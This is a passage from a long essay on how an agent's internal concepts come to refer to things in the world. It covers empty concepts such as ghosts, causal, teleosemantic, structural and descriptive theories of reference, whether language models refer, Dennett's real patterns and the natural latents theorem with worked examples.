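Allowing for "none" doesn't require an agent to reject everything it hasn't seen. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from observations of Uranus, before they had identified Neptune itself. *Unifying Logic and Probability* also describes NET-VISA, a system that looks for nuclear tests among seismic signals, about 90 percent of which are false alarms. For each signal, it has to consider that no earthquake or explosion may have caused it. Of the 27,294 seismic events of magnitude 3 to 4 in 2009, the United Nations' automated bulletin missed 27.4 percent and NET-VISA missed 11.1 percent. Open-universe modelling may not account for all of the difference, because NET-VISA also models in detail how seismic waves travel.

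Reasoning about unknown objects doesn't require an endless list of them either. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) adds a limited number of generic names to those already in the model. The number depends on how deeply the rules nest phrases such as "for every person". A rule that defines a grandmother by relating any three people would need three extra names. These names stand for nobody in particular, and the reasoner can use them without believing that anyone has them.

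In an open-universe model, a number statement can set the number of ghosts to zero, but someone still has to choose "ghost" as a kind of thing to count. If the kinds are badly chosen, like the two groups that k-means finds in evenly spread points, better estimates of how many members they have won't fix the choice.

### Whether laziness is the cause

One could object that laziness has little to do with empty concepts. Imagine an agent whose only latents are a ghost in the attic, the ghost's mood and the temperature of the roof timbers. It recalculates all three every second, so it leaves nothing unevaluated, but its model still contains a ghost. Similarly, *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* describes believers in spirits as very confused, as it does an agent that wrongly believes it lives in the Game of Life, and doesn't mention lazy evaluation in either case.

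BLOG gives a more technical argument for the objection. Its inference method samples partial worlds, which contain only the variables that bear on the evidence and the question, instead of building complete ones. When tracking aircraft, for example, it ignores their positions at times later than both the last observation and the time the question is about. For any well-formed model, and under a standard condition on the sampling, this converges on the answer that the complete model implies. Lazy evaluation done properly therefore saves work without changing the answer, so if the lazy version of a model contains a concept with no referent, the complete version does too.

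The objection is right about the ghost but less convincing about Ada's ancestor. If the agent had to store every latent separately, the ancestor would be in its model only if the agent had put her there, and it would never have room for a million mothers. She is in the model because a two-line rule generates mothers without end. This rule produces the empty latent, but the agent can use it only by evaluating lazily, since otherwise it would never finish working out Ada.

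Lazy evaluation can also leave two parts of an agent's model in conflict. According to *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, an agent that learns something new should usually have to update only a small part of its model. Seeing a bird fly past the office, for example, shouldn't change its estimate of the price of petrol. Updating this way saves effort, but the agent may not check the new fact against the rest of its model. A pupil may learn in a biology lesson that humans descend from other primates and still keep the template in which every human has a human mother, because no question has required the pupil to use both.

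Agents may also store the results of difficult calculations for later use, and those results can become inconsistent with the rest of the agent's model. A woman who decided as a child that her attic was haunted may keep that conclusion long after she has rejected the reasons for it. She might have to reflect a lot to find and correct the inconsistency.

Emmy can't carry out a complete check, because she can't expand her whole model. But even a complete check would find only some of the empty concepts. It would expose the inventor's machine and the pupil's template, since each conflicts with something else in the model. The concept of a ghost that has no body and leaves traces only when it chooses may not conflict with anything. An agent could work out the ghost's mood, memories and reasons for being on the stairs without finding a contradiction.

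## What would make an internal concept refer to something

An agent can check its whole model for contradictions and still keep a ghost in it, so whatever makes a concept refer must lie at least partly outside the model. Philosophers have long proposed rules of the kind Wentworth wanted, though usually for words and thoughts rather than for variables in a causal graph. They have based reference on what activates a concept, what the concept is for, the structure it shares with the world, or the description that goes with it.

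A good rule has to distinguish misapplied concepts from empty ones. The concept of a person is misapplied when cooling timbers activate it, and the concept of a ghost is empty if there are no ghosts. The proposals mostly agree about the concept of a tree but differ a great deal over misapplied and empty concepts.

### Whatever reliably causes it

The simplest rule is that a concept refers to whatever reliably activates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the current interest in this rule to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe. The entry illustrates the idea with a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin called Trudy. It is a photograph of Judy because she stood in front of the camera. Resemblance can't explain this, because the photograph looks just as much like Trudy.

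Some versions of the rule replace causation with statistical dependence, which one can measure. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X, Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H(X)$, the entropy of $X$, measures the uncertainty about $X$, and $H(X \mid Y)$ measures the average uncertainty about $X$ left after learning $Y$. Suppose there is a tree ahead half the time, and an agent's tree concept is active in 90 percent of those cases and 10 percent of the others. Knowing whether the concept is active reduces the uncertainty about the tree from 1 bit to about 0.47, so the concept carries about 0.53 bits of information about trees. If there are never any ghosts, $H(X)$ is zero for ghosts, so no concept can carry information about them.

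Mutual information is symmetric, so the tree also carries 0.53 bits about the agent's concept, yet the tree doesn't stand for the concept. Yetman therefore makes carrying information only one of four conditions for representation, and the other three concern how the system uses that information.

Jerry Fodor raised a harder problem in 1984, now known as the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a brain state that dogs normally trigger but a horse in poor light can trigger too. When the horse triggers it, we want to say the person has mistaken the horse for a dog. But if the state refers to whatever triggers it, it refers to dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light, and the person made no mistake.

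If an internal state refers to whatever it correlates with best, the person who has it can never be wrong. Suppose someone meets 40 dogs, 50 horses in daylight and 10 horses at dusk, and the state occurs for all the dogs and for the horses at dusk. The person is right about 90 of the 100 animals if the state refers to dogs, but about all 100 if it refers to dogs-or-horses-at-dusk, so the second reading has the better correlation.

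A dog activates the concept of a dog through reflected light and an image on the retina, and the concept correlates with these at least as well as with the dog. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, argue that a theory must exclude both the causes that activate a concept by mistake and the intermediate causes, which they call "the hard problem". Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a piece of texture, and correlations alone don't determine which.

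Stampe answered that only the causes that operate in normal conditions count. A tree usually adds a ring every year, so twelve rings mean twelve years of growth, even though a very bad year might add none. Similarly, horses don't activate the dog concept in good light. Fodor objected that this doesn't explain why the concept should still refer only to dogs at dusk. One could as easily say that it refers to dogs in daylight and to dogs or horses at dusk.

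Fodor proposed instead that the mistaken causes depend on the correct one. Horses at dusk activate the concept only because dogs do. If dogs stopped activating it, horses would stop too, but if people learned to recognise horses at dusk, dogs would go on activating it. This deals with the horse, but not with things that people can't tell apart. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals that people once took for a single one, jade. For those people, neither mineral could have stopped activating the concept unless the other did too, so the dependence ran both ways. Critics also ask why one physical trigger should depend on another. The obvious answer is that people take the horse for a dog, but that assumes the concept already refers to dogs.

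Under Robert Rupert's more concrete Best Test Theory (1999), a concept refers to the natural kind whose members activate it at the highest rate. In the example, dogs activate the state 40 times out of 40 and horses 10 times out of 60, so the state refers to dogs, and its activations by horses at dusk are mistakes. "Dog or horse at dusk" isn't a candidate because it isn't a natural kind. The theory covers only concepts of natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances, so it doesn't apply to the concept of a chair.

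Causal rules have the most trouble with empty concepts. If a concept refers to whatever activates it, the believer's ghost concept refers to cooling timbers, and she is right every time she thinks there is a ghost on the stairs. The philosopher Angela Mendelovici describes a similar case, in which a person thinks of certain objects as intrinsically heavy, meaning heavy wherever they are. Nothing has that property, but anvils activate the person's concept every time, so a causal rule would take it to mean "heavy on Earth". Yet the person will expect an anvil to be hard to lift on the Moon, which makes sense only if the concept means more than that.

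*Dialogue on what it means for something to have a function* raises the same objection using the example of Santa Claus, whom a brain can represent without any causal contact with him. The usual reply is that such concepts are built from other concepts. A person can build the concept of a unicorn from the concepts of a horse and a horn, which are caused by real horses and horns. This is a good reply, but accepting it means giving up the idea that causes alone fix the referent of every concept.

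### What the concept is for

The height of a column of mercury depends on both temperature and air pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same column could serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge, and its function settles which it measures. Teleosemantics, a view associated especially with Ruth Millikan, applies this idea to minds by holding that a concept refers to what it has the function of tracking. Most versions take a thing's function to be whatever natural selection or some similar process selected it for, according to the encyclopedia's entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*.

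Functions allow for mistakes because a thing can fail to do what it is for. The woman from the crowded house learned her template for a person overhead because it helped her anticipate her family's movements. Its function is therefore to track people, and it fails at this when cooling timbers activate it. The conditions that matter are those in which she learned the template, so nobody has to decide what counts as normal light or a normal house.

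It can be unclear what a process selected something for. Imagine rabbits with neurons that fire at the sight of a dog and make the rabbits freeze. Natural selection would favour these rabbits, but it isn't obvious whether the neurons' function is to detect dogs or anything that looks like a dog. Defenders of selection-based accounts answer that, of the things that look like dogs, only dogs eat rabbits. Critics reply that "predator with such-and-such features" would then explain the rabbits' survival better than "dog" does. Either way, selection history rules out some candidates that correlation does not, such as horses that set off the neurons at dusk.

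The most famous objection to teleosemantics is Donald Davidson's Swampman (1987). Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of Davidson. *What really lives in the swamp* describes the copy as giving thoughtful answers to questions, just as Davidson would. Swampman seems to have thoughts about trees and people, but he has no history of selection, so teleosemantics implies that his thoughts refer to nothing.

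Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, accepts that Swampman's inner states represent nothing at the moment he appears. He argues that we use representations to explain how a creature copes successfully with its surroundings, and that it is unclear whether anything Swampman is disposed to do counts as success yet. Once Swampman starts to act, he will repeat what works and change what doesn't, and this learning gives his inner states functions.

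Shea builds on Fred Dretske's account of reference, which is based on learning by reward. Suppose an animal learns to reach to the right when a light comes on, because the light indicates a peanut on that side. The reward strengthens the habit, and the new inner state is about whatever explains why the habit formed, which is the peanut on the right. On this account, the animal's own history is enough to determine what the state is about, without appeal to evolution.

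Fodor also objected to learned functions. If a horse had appeared at dusk just before the end of someone's training with dogs, it would have activated the new concept too, so perhaps the pupil learned "dog or horse at dusk". Dretske's approach considers only the things that actually established the habit, and no horse appeared during the training. That seems right for this case, but it helps less when the training included both animals and nobody corrected the confusion.

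Many people will find Shea's reply to Swampman counterintuitive. In his first second, Swampman can see a tree and is ready to walk around it, and an observer could predict his behaviour exactly as well as Davidson's, so many will feel that he is already thinking about the tree. This objection matters little for agents that learn their concepts, because they have the history that Swampman lacks.

Abram Demski has brought teleosemantics into agent foundations, the study of idealised agents as a way to understand advanced AI. In *Teleosemantics!*, he says a symbol means whatever an optimisation process has shaped it to reflect accurately. The process could be evolution, the training of a neural network or a person's own thinking. A map and a city carry the same information about each other, but on this account the map is about the city, and not the reverse, because the mapmaker changes the map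 to fit the city. Demski hopes an account of meaning will help people tell when an AI system is honest, which requires knowing what its symbols mean.

*Teleosemantics & Swampman* distinguishes two things Demski might mean by optimisation. A thing is historically optimised if some process actually shaped it, and structurally optimised if it looks as though one did. Swampman's thoughts are structurally optimised from the start, so on the structural reading they refer immediately. But the atoms of a gas somewhere in the universe may briefly spell out "1+1=2", and on this reading they would mean something too. On the historical reading, Demski suggests, Swampman's brain would soon begin to correct his thoughts as he looked around, which is close to Shea's answer. Demski finds both readings reasonable and doesn't choose between them.

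Ghosts are a harder case for this approach than Swampman. A believer adjusts her ghost concept in response to what she hears, aiming to be accurate about ghosts, so one could say that the concept's function is to track ghosts, even though it can never do so. But suppose the concept survived in her family because it kept children off a rotten attic floor. If past success strictly determined reference, "ghost" would refer to unsafe floors, and her belief that the ghost is sad would be about a floor.

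### Sharing the world's structure

A street map can guide a visitor because the streets on the paper cross where the real streets cross. Structural accounts say that a model refers to a part of the world in the same way, by having the same pattern of relations. If $\varphi$ assigns a thing in the world to each element of the model, it preserves the structure when

$$R(a, b) \iff S(\varphi(a), \varphi(b))$$

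for every pair of elements, where $R$ is a relation in the model and $S$ is a relation in the world. The two relations can be of different kinds. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of "place cells" in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places have strong connections, so the pattern of connections matches the layout of the maze. Some models of how rats plan routes suggest that the rat uses this match to find the shortest way to a goal.

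In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Suppose a believer's model contains three ghosts called Edith, Rose and May. Edith is Rose's mother, and Rose is May's. The believer's shelf holds a kettle, a cup and a spoon. We can define a new relation, "zogs", so that the kettle zogs the cup, the cup zogs the spoon, and it holds between no other pair. If Edith corresponds to the kettle, Rose to the cup and May to the spoon, then "zogs" matches "is the mother of" exactly.

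We can make any three things fit a given three-part structure, because we are free to define the relation between them afterwards. So when we say that something in the world has a given structure, we are saying only that the world contains enough things. If matching structure were all a concept needed to refer, every concept would refer to something unless the world had too few objects.

Banning invented relations like "zog" would not solve the problem, because ordinary relations can also share a structure. "Is heavier than" is not an invented relation, and it has the same structure among the things on the shelf as "is an ancestor of" has among the ghosts.

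Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, best known from *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), reaches a similar conclusion about names. Take a garden that contains only a tree, a bench and a dog. The dog is barking and sitting under the tree. Now move every referent one place around the circle, so that the bench replaces the tree, the dog replaces the bench and the tree replaces the dog:

| Expression | Usual referent | Permuted referent |
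|---|---|---|
| "the tree" | the tree | the bench |
| "the bench" | the bench | the dog |
| "the dog" | the dog | the tree |
| "barks" | applies to the dog | applies to the tree |
| "is under" | holds from the dog to the tree | holds from the tree to the bench |

Suppose we reassign the names "the dog", "the tree" and "the bench" so that "the dog" refers to the tree, and we reinterpret the other words to match. "Barks" now applies to whatever replaces a barking thing, so it applies to the tree, and "the dog barks" is still true. "The dog is under the tree" is also still true, and "the bench barks" is still false. If the real dog falls silent, "the dog barks" becomes false on both readings. The same method works for all six ways of assigning the three names to the three objects. So even a complete list of the true sentences, in every possible situation, doesn't determine what the names refer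 to.

The usual reply is that causation, as well as truth, ties a concept to the world. The dog activates the agent's dog concept and the tree doesn't, which rules out the permuted reading. Putnam answered that talk of causes is just more theory, and that one can reinterpret the word "causes" in the same way as "barks". David Lewis replied in 1984 that the causal theory requires dogs to cause the concept, not just that the sentence "dogs cause my dog concept" come out true on some reading. Lewis seems right, since dogs could still activate the concepts of an agent that had no word for causation.

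A second way to restrict the mappings is to count only those the agent uses. Williams, drawing on Shea, breaks this into two requirements. The agent's processing has to be sensitive to the relations in the model, and the agent's success has to depend on how closely those relations match the relations in the world. The colours of someone's neurons might happen to match a pattern in her surroundings, but this mapping fails the first requirement because nothing in her brain responds to those colours. Distances in a frog's pattern of brain activity might match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this mapping fails the second requirement because the match doesn't help the frog catch flies.

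The believer's model of ghosts fails the test of success as a model of the kettle and the cup, because nothing she does with it goes better when the kettle outweighs the cup. A rat's map of a maze passes if the rat finds food faster the better the map fits the maze. Structural accounts of reference therefore need to include causes or functions. They can then explain how an agent uses a whole model to find a route it has never taken, which a list of separate causes doesn't explain.

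### Whatever fits the description

On a descriptive account, each concept comes with a description and refers to whatever satisfies it. A concept is empty if nothing satisfies its description, which is a simpler explanation of emptiness than any other account gives. Nineteenth-century astronomers had the concept of Vulcan, a planet closer to the Sun than Mercury that would explain oddities in Mercury's orbit. No planet fits that description, so the concept is empty. Likewise, if no dead person survives without a body, the concept of a ghost is empty.

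Lewis extended this method in 1970 to whole theories, whose new terms often appear in each other's descriptions. He writes everything the theory claims as a single statement, $T(t_1, \dots, t_n)$, where $t_1$ to $t_n$ are the new terms. The terms refer to the entities $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that make $T(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ true, provided only one set of entities does. The method suits an agent whose latents are defined by their places in a causal graph.

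Whether a concept refers to anything depends on how much its description includes. If a ghost is just whatever makes the stairs creak at night, the concept refers to the cooling timbers, but if a ghost must also have a mood and memories, it refers to nothing. Lewis allowed a term to refer to something that nearly fits its description, which makes partial reference possible.

Saul Kripke's main objection, from lectures he gave in 1970, is that people often refer to things they describe wrongly. Many people believe only one thing about Giuseppe Peano, that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic. Kripke pointed out that Richard Dedekind had found them earlier. If the description fixed the referent, these people would be referring to Dedekind, and their belief would be true. It seems much more natural to say that their belief is about Peano and false. Kripke proposed that a name instead refers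 through a chain of speakers, each of whom learned it from another, going back to the person who first received it.

A descriptivist can include the causal chain in the description, so that "Peano" refers to the man at the start of the chain through which the speaker learned the name. This gives the right answer, but only because the causal chain largely determines whom the name refers to.

The words in a description also need referents. If every word in the model gets its referent only from descriptions made of other words, nothing ties the words to particular things in the world, and by Newman's argument the words for ghosts could again refer to kitchenware. Some concepts must therefore get their referents in another way.

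The table sets out what the accounts imply for three of Wentworth's examples:

| Account | Tree | Temperature | Ghost | Can it tell an empty concept from a misapplied one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Trees, if the account can exclude shadows and retinal images | Average kinetic energy, if it can exclude the thermometer's reading | Cooling timbers, unless the concept has simpler parts | Only with an extra rule for complex concepts |
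| Teleosemantic | Trees, because learning depended on them | Average kinetic energy, because success in heating and cooling things depends on it | Nothing, or whatever kept the concept in use | It explains misapplied concepts well and empty ones less clearly |
| Structural | Whatever has the right relations to other things | The quantity that puts hot and cold things in the right order | Any set of things with the right pattern, or nothing if the agent must use the match | Not by structure alone |
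| Descriptive | Things with trunks, branches and so on | Whatever plays the role that physics gives temperature | Nothing, if the description is rich enough | Yes, provided the words in the description already refer |

A combination of these accounts looks more promising than any of them alone. Causes and learning could fix what simpler concepts refer to, and descriptions could build complex concepts from them. "Person", "dead" and "body" would refer because people have learned them from actual cases. "Ghost" would be empty because nothing fits the description built from them. The woman who hears cooling timbers would still have a concept of people but would be misapplying it. This account leaves open which concepts are simple, and that may differ between agents.

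### Whether language models refer

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a language model trained only on text has no access to what words mean. They imagined two people on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but like the language model, it has never encountered one, so it has no way to connect the word with the fruit.

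The argument is strongest if reference requires direct causal contact, but people refer to Napoleon without having met him. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes two such replies. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's input consists of words whose history of use already connects them to things. Steffen Koch argues that a model can inherit the referents of names through the kind of chain Kripke described.

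These replies make it plausible that a model's words refer. They are less informative about its internal states, since the word "Napoleon" in a printed encyclopedia also refers to Napoleon, though the book has no concepts. Rhee similarly objects that a chain of use doesn't explain how a model's internal organisation uses what it inherits. He suggests that training turns patterns in human language into stable numerical relations, which may give a model a derivative form of reference that depends on people's dealings with the world.

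Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière defend a teleosemantic answer. As Rhee reports it, a model's internal states must carry information about the world to refer to it, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. On this account, the model doesn't need a body. Williams shows that whether its states refer may then depend on how developers trained it.

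Most language models first learn to predict the next piece of text. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but most people hadn't heard and still wrote "Warsaw". A model trained only on prediction would succeed by completing "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Many models are then trained further on people's judgements of whether answers are helpful and honest. Williams argues that producing true answers is part of the task for these models, so "Warsaw" would be a failure. This further training gives a stronger reason to think the model's states have the function of tracking cities, though judges can reward a false answer they believe.

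A model trained only to predict text might track the world because doing so helps it predict. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for instance, it might start from the correct capitals and then introduce mistakes. Yetman argues that representations drive some of language models' behavior, but takes no position on whether they represent the world or only features of text. Landau and Keren argue that similarity between the internal states of different networks can't determine what those states represent.

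Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish the two possibilities. Researchers would alter a model's internal states to bring them closer either to the facts about countries and capitals or to the statistics of how words occur together. The facts and the statistics differ where, for example, writers mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. If moving the states toward the facts improves the model's performance at its own task more than moving them toward the statistics does, that is evidence that the model relies on a match with the world.

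Chen and colleagues (2023) ran part of such a test. They found directions in two models' internal states that corresponded to latitude and longitude, then pushed the states for named cities away from the correct coordinates. The models became much worse at saying which country a city was in. However, both models had trained only on predicting text, so by Williams's standard the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were rather than how true. They also didn't test changing the match with word statistics, so their result doesn't show whether the models were using that match or the match with real locations.

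## Concepts that track recurring structure

Wentworth writes in *The Pointers Problem* that "tree" refers to something because the concept points to a pattern that occurs in many places on Earth. Examining one tree therefore probably gives information about other trees. Someone who finds rings in one oak, for example, can expect rings in the next. Wentworth says this predictive power is "not just a figment of the agent's world-model", and he thinks that even an alien or an AI system with a radically different world model could recognise the repetition.

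He claims both that the pattern exists regardless of what anyone thinks of it and that very different minds would notice it. These claims need separate support, since a mind with the wrong senses might miss a pattern that exists.

Repetition matters because an agent gains from a template only by reusing it. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe a tree from scratch. A template for what trees have in common takes 600 bits, and each tree then takes another 400. The template saves nothing if the agent describes only one tree, but it reduces the total for 100 trees from 100,000 bits to 40,600. If only one tree remained on Earth, with no trace of the others, the template would still fit that tree but would no longer help the agent predict anything else.

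### Patterns that shorten a description

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used this kind of saving to test whether a pattern is real. He was mainly interested in whether people really have beliefs, but he started with patterns of printed dots.

Each of Dennett's figures has 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. A program printed each row as ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which makes five black bars, but it got some dots wrong at random. You can send such a figure to someone by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by sending the rule for the bars and then listing the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

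The saving depends on the number of exceptions. If each dot has a probability $p$ of being wrong, an efficient list of exceptions takes about

$$900 \times \left[-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right] \text{ bits}$$

That comes to 73 bits if 1 percent of the dots are wrong and 730 bits if 25 percent are. At 50 percent it comes to 900 bits, so the rule saves nothing. One of Dennett's figures is so noisy that nobody can see any bars in it. The same program produced it, but mentioning the bars would not shorten its description.

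Naming the figure "F" and sending only that letter doesn't shorten the message, because the receiver would need a name for every figure that could have come up. There are $2^{900}$ of those, so the names would have to be 900 bits long. Some explanations that invoke ghosts have the same fault. If the stairs creak whenever the ghost wants them to, a record of when it wants them to creak is exactly as long as a record of the creaks.

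An observer can fail to see a real pattern. If one rewrote the dots as hexadecimal digits, each standing for four dots, a person would struggle to tell them from a random string, because groups of four don't line up with bars of ten. Similarly, expert chess players recall a position from a real game far better than a random arrangement of the same pieces, while novices find both equally hard to recall. Dennett expects creatures with other senses or interests to perceive patterns that people miss. His test therefore supports Wentworth's claim that the pattern exists, but gives little reason to think an alien would recognise it.

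A short description might also fit past data by luck. According to the philosopher James McAllister, Dennett distinguished real patterns from spurious ones by their projectability as well as by how briefly they can be described. A projectable pattern carries over to new cases, as the pattern of rings in one oak carries over to the next.

*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data science complicates Dennett's view of high-level models as compressed descriptions of fine-grained behaviour. Even apart from data science, the view faces the difficulty that a short description may leave out most of the data. "There is an oak here" is far shorter than a list of the positions of the oak's molecules, but nobody could recover the list from it. A complete description would have to add everything the word leaves out, so the concept would shorten it very little.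 The concept saves much more when the data are what people usually want to know about oaks, such as how tall they grow and when they lose their leaves. How much a concept compresses, if at all, therefore depends on which data it is used to describe.

Dennett also allows that two different patterns in the same data can be equally real. He imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and expects many errors. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder for each prediction. Both make money, and Dennett thinks there may be no further fact that makes one of their patterns the right one.

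### When one agent's concept must appear in another's model

If Jones and Brown can both be right, an alien might make excellent predictions about forests without anything like our concept of a tree. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when this can't happen. They start from a problem they credit to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, which is that models with very different internal structure can make exactly the same predictions.

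Two agents, Alice and Bob, have separate world models with different latents. Both models include two variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. These might be what one would find in two different woods. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of $X_1$ and $X_2$. It also assumes that each agent's latent, $\Lambda$, accounts for all the dependence between the two variables:

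$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation and illustrate it with a die of unknown bias. Each roll is evidence about the bias and therefore about the other rolls. Once we know the bias, though, we learn nothing more about one roll by seeing another.

The other important condition is redundancy, which requires each variable by itself to determine the latent:

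$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are small patches of a picture of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is roughly redundant, since either patch reveals it. A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Temperature is approximately natural over distant chunks of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Any one chunk gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed motion in one chunk gives almost no information about the motion in another. Wentworth and Lorell call such chunks "observables", although nobody could sense the state of every particle in one. The proof requires only that the two models agree about the chunks.

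According to the theorem, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of whatever mediating latent Bob uses if and only if hers is natural.

A natural latent is enough because Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's. Bob's latent mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so once its value is fixed, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, and so are $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. But these both equal Alice's latent, so they always match, which independent quantities can't do if they vary. If Alice's latent could still be either 0 or 1, for example, $f_1(X_1)$ would sometimes be 0 while $f_2(X_2)$ was 1. Her latent must therefore have a single value for each value of Bob's. This argument uses only the redundancy of her latent and the mediation of his, so a mediator determines every redundant latent.

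Nothing else gives the guarantee, because Bob can choose any latent that mediates. He could use $X_1$ itself, which mediates trivially because anyone who already knows $X_1$ has nothing left to learn about it from $X_2$. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could equally use $X_2$, so her latent must also be a function of $X_2$. Being a function of each variable is the redundancy condition, and the theorem already assumes that her latent mediates.

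If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same variables, each can work out the other's, so they can't differ in the way Jones and Brown do. Suppose neither Jones nor Brown knows at the start which regularities the series has, and Brown's extra regularity appears in both halves. Seeing it in the first half would help Brown predict the second, so a latent that leaves it out doesn't mediate between the halves. The drawback of this uniqueness is that many data sets that contain patterns by Dennett's test have no natural latent.

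Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to keep their concepts when their theories change. De Blanc's agent, whose goal was to keep a region at a set temperature, had trouble interpreting that goal when quantum mechanics replaced its model of atoms. Suppose temperature is a natural latent over two sets of instrument readings from the region. If the new theory makes the same predictions about the readings and has some latent that accounts for the dependence between the two sets, that latent determines the temperature. The agent could then restate its goal in the new theory, even if that theory defined atoms differently or not at all.

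The theorem is also relevant to Wentworth's original question of whether a latent stands for some function $g(w)$ of the world's state. A natural latent comes with two such functions, which compute it from $X_1$ and $X_2$ respectively and always agree if the model is right. Temperature seems to refer to something partly because we can check thermometers at opposite ends of a room against each other.

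### A coin, its bias and its median

Real cases seldom satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The error in mediation, $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$, is the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share once we know the mediating latent. The error in redundancy, $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, is the uncertainty about the redundant latent that may remain after seeing only one of the variables. Their theorem bounds how uncertain one can be about a redundant latent $\Lambda'$ after learning a mediator $\Lambda$:

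$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \leq \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

In the worked example, a character called Carol has a biased coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She tosses it 1,000 times and finds the median result, which is heads if more than half the tosses are heads. She then does the same with another 1,000 tosses.

The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is zero. The median is nearly redundant, because the two batches almost always have the same median unless the coin is close to fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. A rough check gives a similar figure. A thousand tosses are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is uncertain only if the bias is within about 0.03 of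 one half. That range covers about 6 percent of the possible biases, each with up to one bit of uncertainty.

The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. Wentworth and Lorell note that a more careful use of the proof reduces the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits if one approximates the number of heads with a bell curve, compared with a full bit before any tosses.

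An agent that thinks in terms of bias can therefore almost always work out what another agent means by a "heads coin" or a "tails coin". An agent that knows only that the median is heads, however, can't tell whether the bias is 0.6 or 0.9, and the two batches share that information too. The median is close to redundant, but it leaves much of the dependence between the batches unexplained, so it isn't a natural latent.

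### Two pairs of bits

Two smaller cases show what the conditions demand. In one, a fair coin toss $S$ appears in both variables, and each variable also contains a private fair toss of its own:

$$X_1 = (S, N_1), \qquad X_2 = (S, N_2)$$

The shared bit $S$ is a natural latent. We can read it off either variable, and once we know it, the private tosses are independent. If Alice instead used $S$ together with $N_1$, her latent would also mediate, but it would fail the redundancy condition by one bit because $X_2$ contains no information about $N_1$. If Bob used only $S$, nobody could compute Alice's latent from his.

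In the other case, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are single fair bits that agree 90 percent of the time. No exact natural latent exists. Redundancy requires $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ to agree every time, and since all four combinations of the bits can occur, both functions must give the same output for every input. The only redundant latent is therefore a constant, which explains none of the dependence between the bits. That dependence is about 0.53 bits, the same as for the agent whose tree concept matched the presence of a tree 90 percent of the time.

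Using $X_1$ itself as the latent removes all the dependence between $X_1$ and $X_2$, but leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the latent for someone who sees only $X_2$. A better latent is a hidden fair bit that $X_1$ and $X_2$ each copy independently, with an error 5.3 percent of the time. The copies then agree 90 percent of the time, as required.

| Data | Latent | Dependence left unexplained | Uncertainty about the latent after seeing the less informative variable |
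|---|---|---|---|
| A shared bit plus private noise | The shared bit | 0 | 0 |
| A shared bit plus private noise | The shared bit and $N_1$ | 0 | 1 bit |
| A shared bit plus private noise | A constant | 1 bit | 0 |
| Bits that agree 90% of the time | A constant | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| Bits that agree 90% of the time | $X_1$ | 0 | 0.47 bits |
| Bits that agree 90% of the time | A hidden bit that both copy | 0 | 0.30 bits |

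The hidden bit is much easier to recover from more copies. If $X_1$ contains five noisy copies and $X_2$ another five, the bit still mediates exactly, and the uncertainty about it after seeing one group falls from 0.30 bits to less than 0.01. Wentworth and Lorell likewise recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two groups of 500, because their error bounds get worse as the number of variables grows.

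Besides saving space, repetition can therefore make a concept more natural: the more often a pattern recurs, the closer the concept that summarises it can come to being natural. One stunted oak is a poor guide to what oaks are like, but an agent would learn nearly the same thing about oaks from either of two woods with a hundred oaks each.

### What the concept of a ghost tracks

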